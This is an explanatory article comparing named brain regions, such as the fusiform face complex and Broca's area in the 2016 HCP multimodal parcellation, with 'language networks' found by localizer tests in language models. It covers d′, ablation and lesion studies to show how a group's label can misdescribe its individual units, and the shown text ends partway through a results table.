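# Brain atlases and the naming of artificial neurons: when a label for a region misdescribes its units

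## What a region's name says about the units inside it

A brain atlas is a map that divides the brain into named regions. Neuroscientists use atlases as a shared reference, so that two laboratories scanning different people can both report activity in "area 55b" and mean the same region. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, similarly name groups of units after mental functions or parts of the brain. A unit is one of the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In both fields the name belongs to a group, and it remains open how much a reader can infer from it about any single member.

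*A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* (Glasser, Coalson and colleagues, 2016) divides each half of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into 180 areas, or parcels, with borders where several properties of the tissue change sharply. One parcel has the label FFC, short for "fusiform face complex". It lies on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, and includes tissue that responds strongly when a person looks at faces.

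The example from artificial networks is a "language network" inside a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. Most such models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each read from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their own result to it. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) treats each number in the stream after each block as one unit. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units. The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve invented non-words, then ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. They called the top-ranked units, typically the top 1%, the model's language network. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 1,310 units.

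### Neurons, voxels and units

A neuron in the brain is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses, and its response to a picture or a word is usually the rate of those pulses. Electrodes can record single neurons, but the common brain scanning method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), cannot. It tracks oxygen in the blood and returns one value at a time for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. A typical voxel is 2.5 millimetres on a side and pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*. Olman (2023), in *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data*, warns against treating that value as a sign of one uniform response, since intermingled groups of neurons inside the voxel may be representing different things at the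 same time.

A parcel's activity is an average over many voxels, each of which is already an average over many neurons. Van Essen and Glasser (2018), in *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex*, describe the macaque monkey's primary visual cortex (V1) as about 1,000 repeating modules in each hemisphere, with some 200,000 neurons per module. The label V1 therefore covers around 200 million neurons in each hemisphere.

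Researchers use the word "neuron" loosely when describing artificial networks. Strictly, an artificial neuron is a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, a component of each transformer block. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) study neurons of this sort in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. AlKhamissi and colleagues study coordinates of the residual stream, as do Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025), who say so explicitly in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. These coordinates are units but not neurons in the strict sense, so a claim about 1% of them is not automatically comparable with a claim about 1% of neurons.

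### How researchers decide what a unit responds to

A neuron, voxel or unit is selective for faces if it responds more to faces than to other things. A common measure of how much more is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to other things) / s

where s is the spread (the standard deviation) of the responses within each category. If the two spreads differ, s² is the average of the two variances. A d′ of 0 means no preference, and a d′ of 1 means that the two averages lie one standard deviation apart. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, use the term "face units" for recording sites in the monkey brain whose d′ for faces is above 1. The cut-off is a convention. Each of those sites, moreover, picks up the pulses of several neighbouring neurons, so a little averaging has taken place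 even there.

A localizer is a test that uses such a preference to choose members for a group. The experimenter presents a condition of interest, such as sentences, and a matched control, such as non-words, and keeps the voxels or units that respond more to the condition of interest. AlKhamissi and colleagues reused the sentences and non-words from a localizer that neuroscientists already used on people. They ranked units by Welch's t, a statistic closely related to d′. With n items in each condition, t = d′ × √(n/2), so t and d′ rank units in the same order, but with 240 items per condition t is about 11 times as large. A unit with a d′ of only 0.2, whose responses to the two conditions overlap almost completely, therefore has a t of about 2.2, which passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

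A unit's preference does not show that the rest of the system uses it. Researchers test for that with ablation, in which they silence or replace chosen units and see what the network can no longer do. Setting units to zero is simplest, but Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that this can do damage unrelated to the units' importance, because it pushes the network's activity outside its normal range. Han and colleagues mainly substitute the values that the same neurons take on a slightly altered version of the problem, and compare the results with those from using zeros and average values.

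All of this assumes that a unit responds to one thing, and often it does not. Interpretability researchers call a property of the input that a network represents a feature. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives examples ranging from the edge of an object to the Golden Gate Bridge, and notes that features do not match up neatly with single units. A network often represents a feature as a direction across many units, meaning a particular pattern of higher and lower activity among them. A single unit may therefore help represent several features, and it is called polysemantic if those features are unrelated. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, describes an artificial neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron does not respond to snakes or ferrets, as it should if it were detecting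 a common theme such as sleekness. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for a brain neuron that responds to several variables of a task or to combinations of them. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* distinguishes it from pure selectivity, in which a neuron responds to only one variable, and divides it into linear and nonlinear forms. Suppose that seeing a face adds 5 pulses a second to a neuron's rate and that having to name the picture adds 3. The mixing is linear if a face that the animal has to name adds 8, and nonlinear if it adds some other amount, such as 15 or 0, because the sum of the separate effects then fails to predict the response. He and colleagues treat mixed selectivity and polysemantic units as one problem that the two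 fields share. The terms still differ in meaning, because the variables that a brain neuron mixes may well belong together in the animal's task, whereas a polysemantic unit can respond to things as unrelated as cats and cars.

### Location, kind and function

Someone who uses a region's name may be claiming that its units are in a certain place, that they are all of one type, or that they have a certain function. These claims need different evidence, and a name can be right about the units' location but wrong about their type and function.

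The location claim is the most modest. Glasser and colleagues describe a parcellation as a map of "where we are in the brain", and many of their labels give only a location. According to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, TPOJ3 stands for the third area at the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. Such a label can be correct even if nobody knows what the tissue does. In a language model, the location is a list of addresses, each with a block number and a position in the stream. The list is exact, and anyone with the same model and the same 480 items can reproduce it. But it is a location in a weaker sense than a parcel's, because a parcel is a continuous piece of tissue, while the 1,310 units are scattered over many blocks. Their order within a block means nothing, so units don't have neighbours as cells do.

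The kind claim is that a region's members resemble one another, and differ from outsiders, in ways that matter. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) make this claim explicitly in their title, *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*. In philosophy, a natural kind is a grouping that exists whether or not anyone finds it convenient, such as gold, unlike "things in this drawer". They argue that the language network qualifies partly because its areas are strongly connected and it works the same way however language is received or produced.

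An atlas border supports much less. Van Essen and Glasser define a cortical area as a region that differs reliably from its neighbours in function, in architecture (the make-up of its cells and fibres), in connectivity or in topographic organization (an orderly layout such as a map of the visual field). Because this definition compares a region with its neighbours, two patches inside the same area can still differ from each other, and Van Essen and Glasser readily accept areas that contain distinct subareas or repeating modules. The word "complex" in FFC marks such a case. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* that the parcel contains two distinct face regions, which the group map could not separate, probably because averaging over people blurred them.

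The claim that the units in a named group are all of one kind has even less initial support in a language model than in the brain, since any list of 131,072 scores has a top 1%. Even a model with random weights, which had learned nothing, would yield a "language network" of 1,310 units. The researcher sets the size of the group by choosing the cut-off, and its members may have nothing in common beyond their rank.

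The word "face" in "fusiform face complex" is a claim about function, and so is nearly all of the name "language network". A localizer is a start at testing such a claim, and ablation is better, but tests with many other kinds of input are also necessary, because a group of units that serves faces and ten other things will still pass a test with faces. In practice, a label for a place easily becomes a label for a function. *Reduced functional connectivity between central representations of V1 and foveal-biased face-selective region*, a study of people who have lost their central vision, combines the atlas parcel FFC with a second parcel, PIT, and calls the result the "face area". The researchers had reason to do this, since both parcels line up with clusters of activity in an experiment with faces. But the parcels come from a group average, and the researchers assumed the function of the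 tissue inside that outline in any given person.

Even a well-founded claim about a region's function holds only at a certain level of detail. V1 is clearly visual, but its neurons differ in whether they prefer a certain orientation, direction of motion, colour or depth. The name "primary visual cortex" doesn't specify these preferences.

### Two groups with the same average

A calculation shows how much a group's average can leave open. Take two groups of 100 artificial units and present them with pictures of faces and, as the control, pictures of houses. In group A, 20 units respond strongly to faces, with a value of 11, and respond to houses with a value of 1. The other 80 respond to both with a value of 1. In group B all 100 units respond weakly to faces, with a value of 3, and to houses with a value of 1. The average face preference, faces minus houses, is:

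Group A: (20 × 10 + 80 × 0) / 100 = 2

Group B: (100 × 2) / 100 = 2

Showing the units more kinds of pictures does not necessarily help. For example, every unit in group B might respond to hands and cars exactly as it does to faces. In group A, 20 of the remaining 80 units might respond only to hands and 20 only to cars, while the other 40 stay at 1 for every picture.

| | Faces | Hands | Cars | Houses |
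|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 20 units | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group A: 20 units | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Group A: 20 units | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Group A: 40 units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Group A: average** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Group B: each of 100 units | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Group B: average** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two groups have the same average in every column, although group A contains several kinds of specialist and group B contains none. A researcher who had tested only faces and houses might have called either group a face area. Averaging over the neurons in a voxel can hide the same difference.

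Inferring that each member of a group has a property because the group has it is the fallacy of division. Group A as a whole prefers faces, but 80 of its 100 units do not. In group B, every unit does prefer faces to houses, so the inference gives a true conclusion, but "face unit" is still the wrong description of a unit that responds just as much to a car as to a face.

Single-unit measurements separate the two groups. If the spread of each unit's responses is 2.5, the 20 face specialists in group A have a d′ of 10/2.5 = 4 and the others have 0, while every unit in group B has 2/2.5 = 0.8. With the cut-off of 1 that Sharma and colleagues use, group A has 20 face units and group B has none, even though the mean d′ is 0.8 in both. If the units fluctuate independently, the pooled signal, averaged over 100 units, has a spread of only 2.5/√100 = 0.25 and a d′ of 2/0.25 = 8. Real neurons share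 some of their fluctuations, which makes the gain smaller, but a region can still look far more selective than any of its units. Whether real face-selective regions resemble group A or group B is an open question. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports recordings from single cells in five people, made to find out how such a region gets its preference.

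Averages can also hide selectivity. If 50 units respond more strongly to faces by 10 and 50 respond more strongly to houses by 10, the average difference is 0 and the group gets no name, even though every unit is selective. Something similar happens in V1, where a typical voxel covers around 25 columns of neurons with a range of preferred orientations, and researchers think these preferences largely cancel out.

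Researchers can read each unit in an artificial network exactly, so they don't have to average over units. But a localizer still averages over stimuli. A unit may have a higher mean response to 240 sentences than to 240 strings of non-words because it responds to verbs, to place names, or to an arbitrary mix of both, and researchers can't tell which from the two means.

Ablating a whole group, like averaging over it, does not distinguish group A from group B. Suppose that later stages of the network add up what they receive. Silencing all of either group then removes 200 points of face preference. The difference appears only when the researcher silences part of a group. Silencing the right 20 units in group A removes the entire face preference and leaves the responses to hands and cars intact. Silencing any 20 units in group B removes a fifth of the response to each of the three categories.

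## How the Human Connectome Project map drew and named 180 areas

A parcel is also a group with an average, and what a reader can learn about its neurons from its name depends on what anatomists measured to draw its border. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann drew the oldest map still in wide use by looking at cells under a microscope. He worked from 1901 to 1909 in the laboratory of Oskar and Cécile Vogt, where he stained slices of brain with a dye that shows cell bodies. Most of the cortex has six layers, and their thickness and the arrangement of their cells vary from place to place. Brodmann drew a border where the pattern changed. *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* (Nieuwenhuys and Broere, 2023) counts 43 numbered areas in his 1909 map of the human cortex. The numbers run up to 52, with gaps for areas he described only in other mammals.

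Brodmann drew his areas by cell layering, not function. Area 17 coincides with the primary visual cortex and area 4 with the primary motor cortex, but he drew both without measuring any brain activity.

The Vogts preferred a stain for myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres. They and their collaborators mapped about 200 areas and concluded that Brodmann had missed many borders. Few colleagues believed them, and one critic, Sholl, called the extent of their subdivision "fantastic". The myelin maps fell out of use, and Brodmann's became the standard reference. When researchers began scanning living brains, they reported locations on a three-dimensional adaptation of Brodmann's map, which soon proved too imprecise for fMRI.

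### From four kinds of measurement to a border

The data for the 2016 map came from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), which scanned about 1,100 healthy young adults. Glasser and colleagues used 449 of them. They drew the map from one group of 210 people, checked it on a second group of 210, and kept the remaining 29 for testing software. They combined four kinds of measurement:

- architecture, meaning the thickness of the cortex and its myelin content, which they estimated from two types of structural scan
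- function, meaning responses during seven tasks
- connectivity, meaning which parts of the cortex fluctuate together while a person rests in the scanner
- topography, meaning the layout of the visual field across visual cortex

People's brains fold differently, and in many regions the folds are a poor guide to where an area lies. The researchers therefore aligned the 210 brains loosely by their folds, then more closely by myelin content and resting activity, and averaged them. They treated each hemisphere as a sheet of about 30,000 points and calculated how steeply each measurement changed at every point. The places of steepest change formed ridges, and the researchers treated a line as a candidate border where the ridges of at least two independent measurements followed it.

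Two neuroanatomists, Glasser and Van Essen, then reviewed the candidate borders. They looked for similar ridges in the other hemisphere, threw out ridges that came from scanner artefacts, and required a robust difference between the areas on either side of the border. A published border in roughly the same place counted in a candidate's favour but was not required. Finally, an algorithm adjusted each border to follow the ridges.

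Area 55b, a small strip in the frontal lobe, shows how the different kinds of evidence combine. It contains little myelin, and more heavily myelinated tissue surrounds it on three sides. It responds strongly when people listen to stories, and this response drops steeply at its border on every side. At rest, its activity fluctuates together with that of PSL, another area related to language, whereas the two eye fields above and below it are connected to a different region.

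The researchers tested the finished map on the second group. For each of 1,050 pairs of neighbouring parcels, they compared the two parcels' averages on 266 measures. At 96% of the borders, the two parcels differed by more than one standard deviation in at least two of four categories of data (thickness, myelin, task responses and resting activity). This is good evidence that neighbouring parcels differ on average, but it is not evidence about their individual neurons.

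### Finding the areas in a new person

The group map shows where an area lies in a typical brain. To find the areas in a particular person, Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign labels. The classifier was a small neural network that received 112 measurements for each point on the cortex. For each area, it estimated the probability that a point belonged to that area, considering only points inside the area's parcel on the group map or within 30 millimetres of it. Each point then took the label with the highest probability.

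The classifier found 98.0% of the areas in the people whose data had trained it and 96.6% in the 210 new people. On average, it missed about six of the 180 areas in a new person's hemisphere. A version that didn't use the task scans found almost as many areas, 96.4%, so researchers can recognize them from anatomy and resting activity.

However, the criterion for "finding" an area was lenient, since an area counted if its size was between one third and three times that of the group parcel. Comparing repeated scans of the same person is a harder test. The researchers measured the overlap of two maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared territory divided by the sum of the two territories. The median for two scans of one person was 0.72. Since each point gets only one label, about 72% of the cortex received the same label both times. For two group maps made from separate sets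 of 210 people, the figure was 96%. Scanner noise, which averaging removes, probably explains some of the gap, but the group map's crisp borders suggest more certainty than anyone has about where the borders lie in a single brain.

People also differ in how their areas are arranged. In 89% of the first group, area 55b in the left hemisphere lay between the two eye fields. In nine people (4%) it had shifted upward, and in twelve (6%) it was in two pieces because the eye fields met in the middle. Smooth stretching cannot fit such a brain to the group map, because stretching never cuts an area in two. Laying the group map over a new brain would therefore mislabel this tissue in about one person in ten. The classifier identified both the shifted and the split versions in all the examples the researchers illustrate, and its results were consistent when the same people were scanned again. The anatomists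 themselves judged whether it was right by inspecting the same kinds of scan, not by examining cells under a microscope.

Area 55b is unlikely to be a rare exception. Dworetsky, Seitzman and colleagues found that many people have patches of cortex that belong to a different network than the same location does in most people. Some of these patches lie along shifted network borders, and others lie at a distance from the network's usual position.

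### Where the names come from

The anatomists kept the older name wherever a new parcel reasonably matched an area in the literature. They matched 83 of the 180 areas, drawing on dozens of studies, and counted the other 97 as new. The map therefore mixes naming systems.

| Label | Meaning | Source of the name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Area 4 | Brodmann's number |
| 55b | Area 55b | A number from an older map of myelin in the frontal lobe |
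| 31pd | Posterior dorsal part of area 31 | Brodmann's number, with letters for position |
| DVT | Dorsal visual transitional area | A new name that combines place and function |
| FEF | Frontal eye field | Place and function |
| FFC | Fusiform face complex | Place and function |
| RSC | Retrosplenial complex | A place; it merges areas 29 and 30, which the scans could not separate |

The HCP scans do not show the cell layers that Brodmann used to define his areas, so in most cases Glasser and colleagues matched a parcel to an older area mainly by its position relative to the folds and to other areas. The match is better supported for area 4 than for most areas, because its cortex is known to be thick and rich in myelin, and both properties are visible in a scan. But a Brodmann number on the 2016 map does not mean that anyone has examined the cells inside the new border.

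The map's full name is HCP-MMP1.0, where MMP stands for "multi-modal parcellation". It has a version number because the researchers expected to revise it as better data arrived. They regard 180 as probably a lower bound, since some parcels are likely to contain several areas. Other parcels may be merged if they turn out to be parts of one larger area with an orderly internal layout. The researchers had already treated the strip of cortex that handles touch and movement this way. They could distinguish five zones there for different parts of the body, but they called these zones "subareas" and left them out of the 180, so the total depends partly on that convention.

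### Two maps with 180 areas each

If the 180 areas are real, anatomists who start from other evidence should find the same ones. Nieuwenhuys and Broere made such a comparison possible by reviving the Vogts' work. They transferred four old studies of myelin, each covering one lobe, onto a single standard brain. The slices in those studies came from only three brains. The resulting map had 182 areas in 2023 and later 180. Nieuwenhuys and Broere found it noteworthy that their count was so close to that of the 2016 map, but two maps with the same number of areas can have entirely different borders.

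In 2024 Nieuwenhuys and Glasser, each an author of one of the maps, published *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*. They had no usable computer file of the myelin map to lay over the other one, so they looked for matches by eye. They relied mainly on an area's position among its neighbours, and folds and myelin content helped in a limited number of cases. They found 61 places where an area or set of areas on one map corresponds to an area or set of areas on the other.

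| Myelin map | 2016 map | Loci | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area | One area | 33 | 67 = 3a |
| One area | Several areas | 13 | 90 = PGi + PGs + PGp + TPOJ2 + TPOJ3 |
| Several areas | One area | 12 | 91 + 92 + 93 = RSC |
| Several areas | Several areas | 3 | 171 + 172 = MT + MST |

The maps agree on an individual area only in the 33 one-to-one matches, about 18% of the 180 areas. The other matches can be very loose. Brodmann's area 19, for example, is a belt of visual cortex that he treated as one area, but the myelin map has 17 areas there and the 2016 map has 13. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser judged that the two sets correspond as a whole, but they could pair only one area from each, area 111 with V6. A scientist who reports activity "in area 19" is therefore naming a region that the two modern maps have refined in conflicting ways.

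The two maps agree best in sensory and motor cortex. Four strips that process touch match areas 3a, 3b, 1 and 2 one to one. V1 and V2 also match, but Nieuwenhuys and Broere took those two from Brodmann because the study they used for the occipital lobe subdivided only area 19. In the temporal lobe, where the myelin map has 63 areas, the maps agree in only two places. One is the pair MT and MST, and the other is the primary auditory cortex, which has 14 areas on the myelin map and five on the 2016 map. Both places are very rich in myelin, and in both the match is between groups of areas, not individual ones. The fusiform face complex is in neither place, so it has no established counterpart on the myelin map.

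Many of the missing matches may be due to the old material. Three brains cannot represent the human population, and the angle at which an anatomist slices a brain affects which borders are visible. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser had also stopped trusting part of the myelin map's frontal lobe and replaced it with a provisional redrawing before comparing the maps. Some of the matches are doubtful too. Area 83 on the myelin map corresponds to VIP, 7AM and PCV together, but VIP contains substantially more myelin than the other two, so one would expect a myelin map to separate it from them.

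### Sharp borders or gradual change

Anatomists have long disagreed about whether the cortex has borders. The Vogts thought areas met at "hairline" boundaries, according to the history in Farrugia, Galdi and colleagues (2024), *Local gradient analysis of human brain function using the Vogt-Bailey Index*. Brodmann accepted that some of his borders were really gradual changes. Percival Bailey and Gerhardt von Bonin went further and argued that most of the cortex is highly uniform.

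Today the main alternative to areas is the gradient, a smooth change in some property across the cortical surface. *From gradients to cognition*, a 2025 review, explains that researchers usually calculate gradients by compressing a large table of connections into a few dimensions. The principal gradient runs from sensory and motor regions to association cortex, the regions that combine information from several senses or deal with abstract thought. *Converging cortical axes* (Wagstyl and Raznahan, 2025) discusses evidence that brain activity and microscopic features of cells both vary along this gradient. A study of visual cortex, *Distinct gradients of cortical architecture capture visual representations and behavior* (2026), found that two gradients of thickness and myelin could be used to predict the locations of previously unknown visual representations.

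Two parcels can differ reliably whether the cortex changes abruptly at their border or gradually across both. Suppose that myelin content rises evenly from 0 to 10 along a strip of cortex. If an anatomist cuts the strip in the middle, the two parts average 2.5 and 7.5. If the cut is a quarter of the way along, they average 1.25 and 6.25. The difference is 5 wherever the cut falls, and it will recur in every brain with the same slope. The 96% of borders that passed the test in the second group could therefore, in principle, be cuts through smooth gradients. The ridges are better evidence of distinct areas, since an even slope has none, and it is hard to explain why ridges in myelin, task responses and connectivity would coincide unless something changes there. But a ridge shows only that the change is steeper there than in the surrounding cortex, so a gradual slope with a few steeper stretches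 would have ridges too.

Farrugia and colleagues measure sharpness more directly. For each point on the cortex, they form a small network from the point and its neighbours and give every pair a weight, from 0 if their activity over time is uncorrelated to 1 if it is identical. They then calculate a scaled version of the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, which is low when the network splits easily into two parts. The Laplacian is a matrix with each point's total weight on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's weight elsewhere. For four points that form two pairs, with weight 1 within a pair and weight c between any two points from different pairs, this eigenvalue is 4c. It is 4 in uniform tissue, where c = 1, and 0.4 at a border where c = 0.1. Areas with sharp borders would appear as regions of high values separated by lines of low values, while a smooth gradient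 would give high values throughout.

Some borders are sharp. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, which maps gene activity in individual cells of the developing brain, reports an abrupt change in the types of neuron between V1 and V2 as early as week 20 of pregnancy. Scans cannot provide such direct evidence about cells. But nearly all anatomists already agreed on V1 and V2, and the finding does not settle whether borders in association cortex are also sharp.

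Other evidence challenges the maps because it suggests that function has borders in different places. For *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex* (2026), Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues scanned 27 people for long enough to map each brain separately. They found sets of small cortical patches whose activity fluctuates together at rest, even though other patches lie between them, and called each set a chain. People had on average 137 chains with 3.4 patches each, or about 465 patches. Most chains disappeared when the researchers averaged the data across people, as Glasser and colleagues did to draw their borders.

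These patches subdivide the areas that anatomists had defined by cell structure, and the patches of one chain usually lie in several areas. Gordon and colleagues propose that an area carries out one kind of processing on several streams of information, while a chain handles one stream in several stages. If they are right, an area's name could correctly describe its cell structure but misdescribe what its patches do. Better scans made the mismatch between function and cell structure clearer, although the researchers had expected the two to line up as scans improved. The two agree reasonably well only in primary sensory and motor cortex. Even there, Brodmann's area 4 contains patches for the foot, hand and mouth that alternate with patches of a network for planning and coordinating whole-body action.

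The patches still fit inside single areas better than they would by chance, so cell structure constrains them to some degree. Hayden, Heilbronner and Yoo nevertheless argue in *Rethinking the centrality of brain areas in understanding functional organization* that neuroscientists should stop treating areas as the central units of brain function. They regard areas as one level of organization among several, alongside networks, gradients, layers and patches. Van Essen and Glasser would not object to these other levels, but they hold that each area performs a unique set of computations. The evidence from sensory cortex supports that view much better than the evidence from the frontal lobe does.

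### What makes a map valid

Anatomists have no list of the true brain areas to check a map against. Eickhoff, Yeo and Genon describe an "explosion" of maps made from MRI scans, and point out that the variety of methods makes it hard to judge how far the maps agree. Varoquaux, Dadi and Mensch (2019), in *What's in a Functional Brain Parcellation?*, discuss what such maps mean and test popular ones on several kinds of data analysis. In this kind of practical test, a map is good if it works well for a given purpose, and different maps may suit different purposes.

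A common statistical test checks whether points in the same parcel are more alike than points in different parcels. *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient* (Zhi, King and colleagues, 2022) shows that even random parcels score highly on this test, because nearby points in the brain tend to behave alike. Suppose the activity of two points has a correlation of 0.8 if they are 5 millimetres apart and 0.4 if they are 25 millimetres apart, whether or not a border separates them. Pairs inside a parcel are mostly close together, so they will look more alike than pairs from different parcels wherever the borders run. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart removes the random map's advantage. In this example, pairs 5 millimetres apart have a correlation of 0.8 both within and across borders.

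A map is also useful when it separates regions that a looser name groups together. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) object to names such as "dorsolateral prefrontal cortex" because they cover regions with very different responses. They used the 2016 map, fitted to each of 449 people, to locate the "multiple-demand" system, a set of regions that become more active in many kinds of difficult task. They compared activity during a memory task, a reasoning task and mental arithmetic with activity in easier or contrasting conditions. Ten parcels in each hemisphere formed a strongly active core, and another 17 responded less strongly. These results located the system much more precisely than before. However, the study was not a fully independent test of the map, because data from the same three tasks, in many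 of the same people, had been used to draw its borders.

The example also shows why names for whole networks are hard to standardize, a problem that Uddin et al. (2023) took up. The multiple-demand regions lie mostly in what other researchers call the fronto-parietal network, but some belong to three other networks. The name "multiple-demand" comes from activity during tasks and "fronto-parietal" from connections at rest, so neither can simply replace the other. Van Essen and Glasser also accept that one area may take part in several overlapping networks.

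The parcels in the multiple-demand system had only modest preferences among the three tasks. Assem and colleagues note that single neurons in the probable corresponding regions of monkey cortex often have mixed selectivity. Names like "reasoning area" or "memory area" would therefore describe these parcels poorly, no matter how exact their borders are, and would describe their neurons even less well.

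## Broca's area: one name over two functional systems

Broca's area, the brain region people most often associate with speech, acquired its supposed function almost fifty years before Brodmann published his map. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a patient named Leborgne to an audience in Paris. *Jackson's Parrot*, an article on speech disorders and Samuel Beckett, recounts that Leborgne could say only the syllable "tan" and a few swear words. Yet his mind seemed unimpaired, and his speech organs were not paralysed. At the autopsy Broca found damage to the third frontal convolution of the left hemisphere, the lowest of three ridges on the side of the frontal lobe. He inferred that this was the seat of "the faculty of articulated language".

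Broca saw only the surface of the damage. He chose not to dissect the brains of Leborgne and a second patient, Lelong, so that later researchers could study them. In 2007 Dronkers and colleagues published scans of both brains, which showed that the damage reached far below the surface.

### A region without agreed limits

Anatomists now call the ridge the inferior frontal gyrus. Brodmann's areas 44 and 45 lie towards the back of it, and researchers usually equate them with two of its visible parts, the pars opercularis and the pars triangularis. According to Ardila, Bernal and Rosselli (2016), in *Why Broca's Area Damage Does Not Result in Classical Broca's Aphasia*, "Broca's area" traditionally meant area 44 alone, and authors began to include area 45 around the 1990s. Hagoort later proposed a "Broca's complex" that adds area 47. Ardila and colleagues' version also includes area 46, part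 of area 6 and structures deep in the brain.

In late 2015 Tremblay and Dick asked 159 language researchers which definition of Broca's area they preferred, and published the answers in *Broca and Wernicke are Dead, or Moving Past the Classic Model*. Half chose the pars opercularis and pars triangularis together, and 23% chose the entire left inferior frontal gyrus. Mesulam had just described the latter definition as so widely accepted that the location was "no longer a subject of scientific debate". Another 8% chose the back third of the gyrus. Two laboratories that report activity "in Broca's area" may therefore be describing different tissue.

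Even the most popular definition is less exact than it looks, because the borders of areas 44 and 45 do not closely follow the brain's folds. Researchers usually locate area 44 on a scan by using an estimate of its average position.

### What happens when the area is damaged

Broca's aphasia is a severe language disorder in which people speak with great effort and leave out much of the grammar. Damage to Broca's area alone does not produce this disorder, as it should if the area were the seat of speech. Neurologists discovered this after X-ray (CT) scanning let them see the extent of damage in living patients. According to Ardila and colleagues, damage confined to the area leaves people with slightly halting speech, rather short sentences and mild grammatical problems. The full disorder requires damage that extends to neighbouring cortex and to the white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres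 underneath.

Strokes rarely destroy Broca's area and spare everything around it, so separating the effects of damage to Broca's area from those of damage to the surrounding tissue takes many patients. *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* (Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues, 2021) studied 134 people at least three months after a stroke in the left frontal lobe. The patients described a picture aloud, and the researchers scored the content, grammar and speed of their speech.

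Damage to area 44 predicted worse speech when the researchers considered only areas 44 and 45, but not when they also took account of seven neighbouring regions. Of those seven, only the front part of the arcuate fasciculus, a fibre tract that connects the frontal lobe with regions further back, predicted the speech scores. When the researchers considered area 44 alone, an increase of one standard deviation in damage went with a fall of 0.436 standard deviations in the speech score. Damage to the tract in the same patients accounted for 0.345 of that fall, or 79%.

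The tract might matter only because it connects Broca's area to the rest of the brain. In that case damage to the area itself should be at least as harmful as damage to the tract. The researchers compared small groups with lesions of similar size, counting a structure as damaged if the patient had lost more than 20% of it:

| Damage | Patients | Mean speech score (60 or below is impaired) |
|---|---|---|
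| Area 44, tract largely spared | 7 | 62.9 |
| Tract, area 44 largely spared | 7 | 55.4 |
| Both | 8 | 55.5 |

Damage to area 44 made no visible difference once the tract was damaged. The groups are tiny, and a patient who has lost a quarter of area 44 may still have enough of it to speak normally. But the analysis of all 134 patients, which used the exact percentage of damage, also favoured no effect of area 44, by a factor of more than eight. Ivanova, Riès and Llorens (2025), in *Revisiting a 150-year-old conundrum on the role of Broca's area*, describe two newer lesion studies with similar results. One, by Herron and colleagues, found no link between damage to the area and any speech or language ability. In the other, by Pracar and colleagues, people with Broca's aphasia had relatively little damage there.

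All these patients were tested long after their strokes, when other tissue could have taken over, so the results do not show that a healthy brain can speak without Broca's area, and Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues do not claim that it can. Fedorenko and colleagues' 2024 review of the language network cites one study in which interfering with the area slowed people's speech, and another, by Hillis and colleagues, in which damage there was associated with difficulty in articulation. The lesion evidence does rule out the simple picture in which one patch of cortex is indispensable for speech.

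### Two kinds of tissue side by side

While neurologists disputed what the area was necessary for, scanning studies linked it to more and more functions, including grammar, working memory, the imitation of actions and the control of attention. Some researchers concluded that it was specialized for language, and others that it was general-purpose. *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) tested whether each view was right about a different part of it.

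The researchers scanned 40 people as they read sentences and lists of non-words. After each sentence or list, the participant saw one word or non-word and had to say whether it had just appeared. The researchers used this task to look for two kinds of voxel inside areas 44 and 45, separately in each person. Voxels that responded more to sentences were candidates for language. Non-words are harder to remember, so voxels that responded more to them were candidates for dealing with mental effort of any kind.

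Researchers then tested the candidates with six more tasks. Participants did mental arithmetic, remembered locations or digits, and did three tasks that required suppressing a habitual response, including the Stroop task. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and between 13 and 16 people did each one. The table gives the difference between the harder and the easier version, as a percentage of the scanner signal. The reading column gives the contrast used to choose the voxels, measured in a separate scanning run that played no part in that choice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase.

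| Voxels | Reading | Arithmetic | Locations | Digits | Suppression 1 | Suppression 2 | Stroop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, area 45 | 0.35* | −0.02 | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
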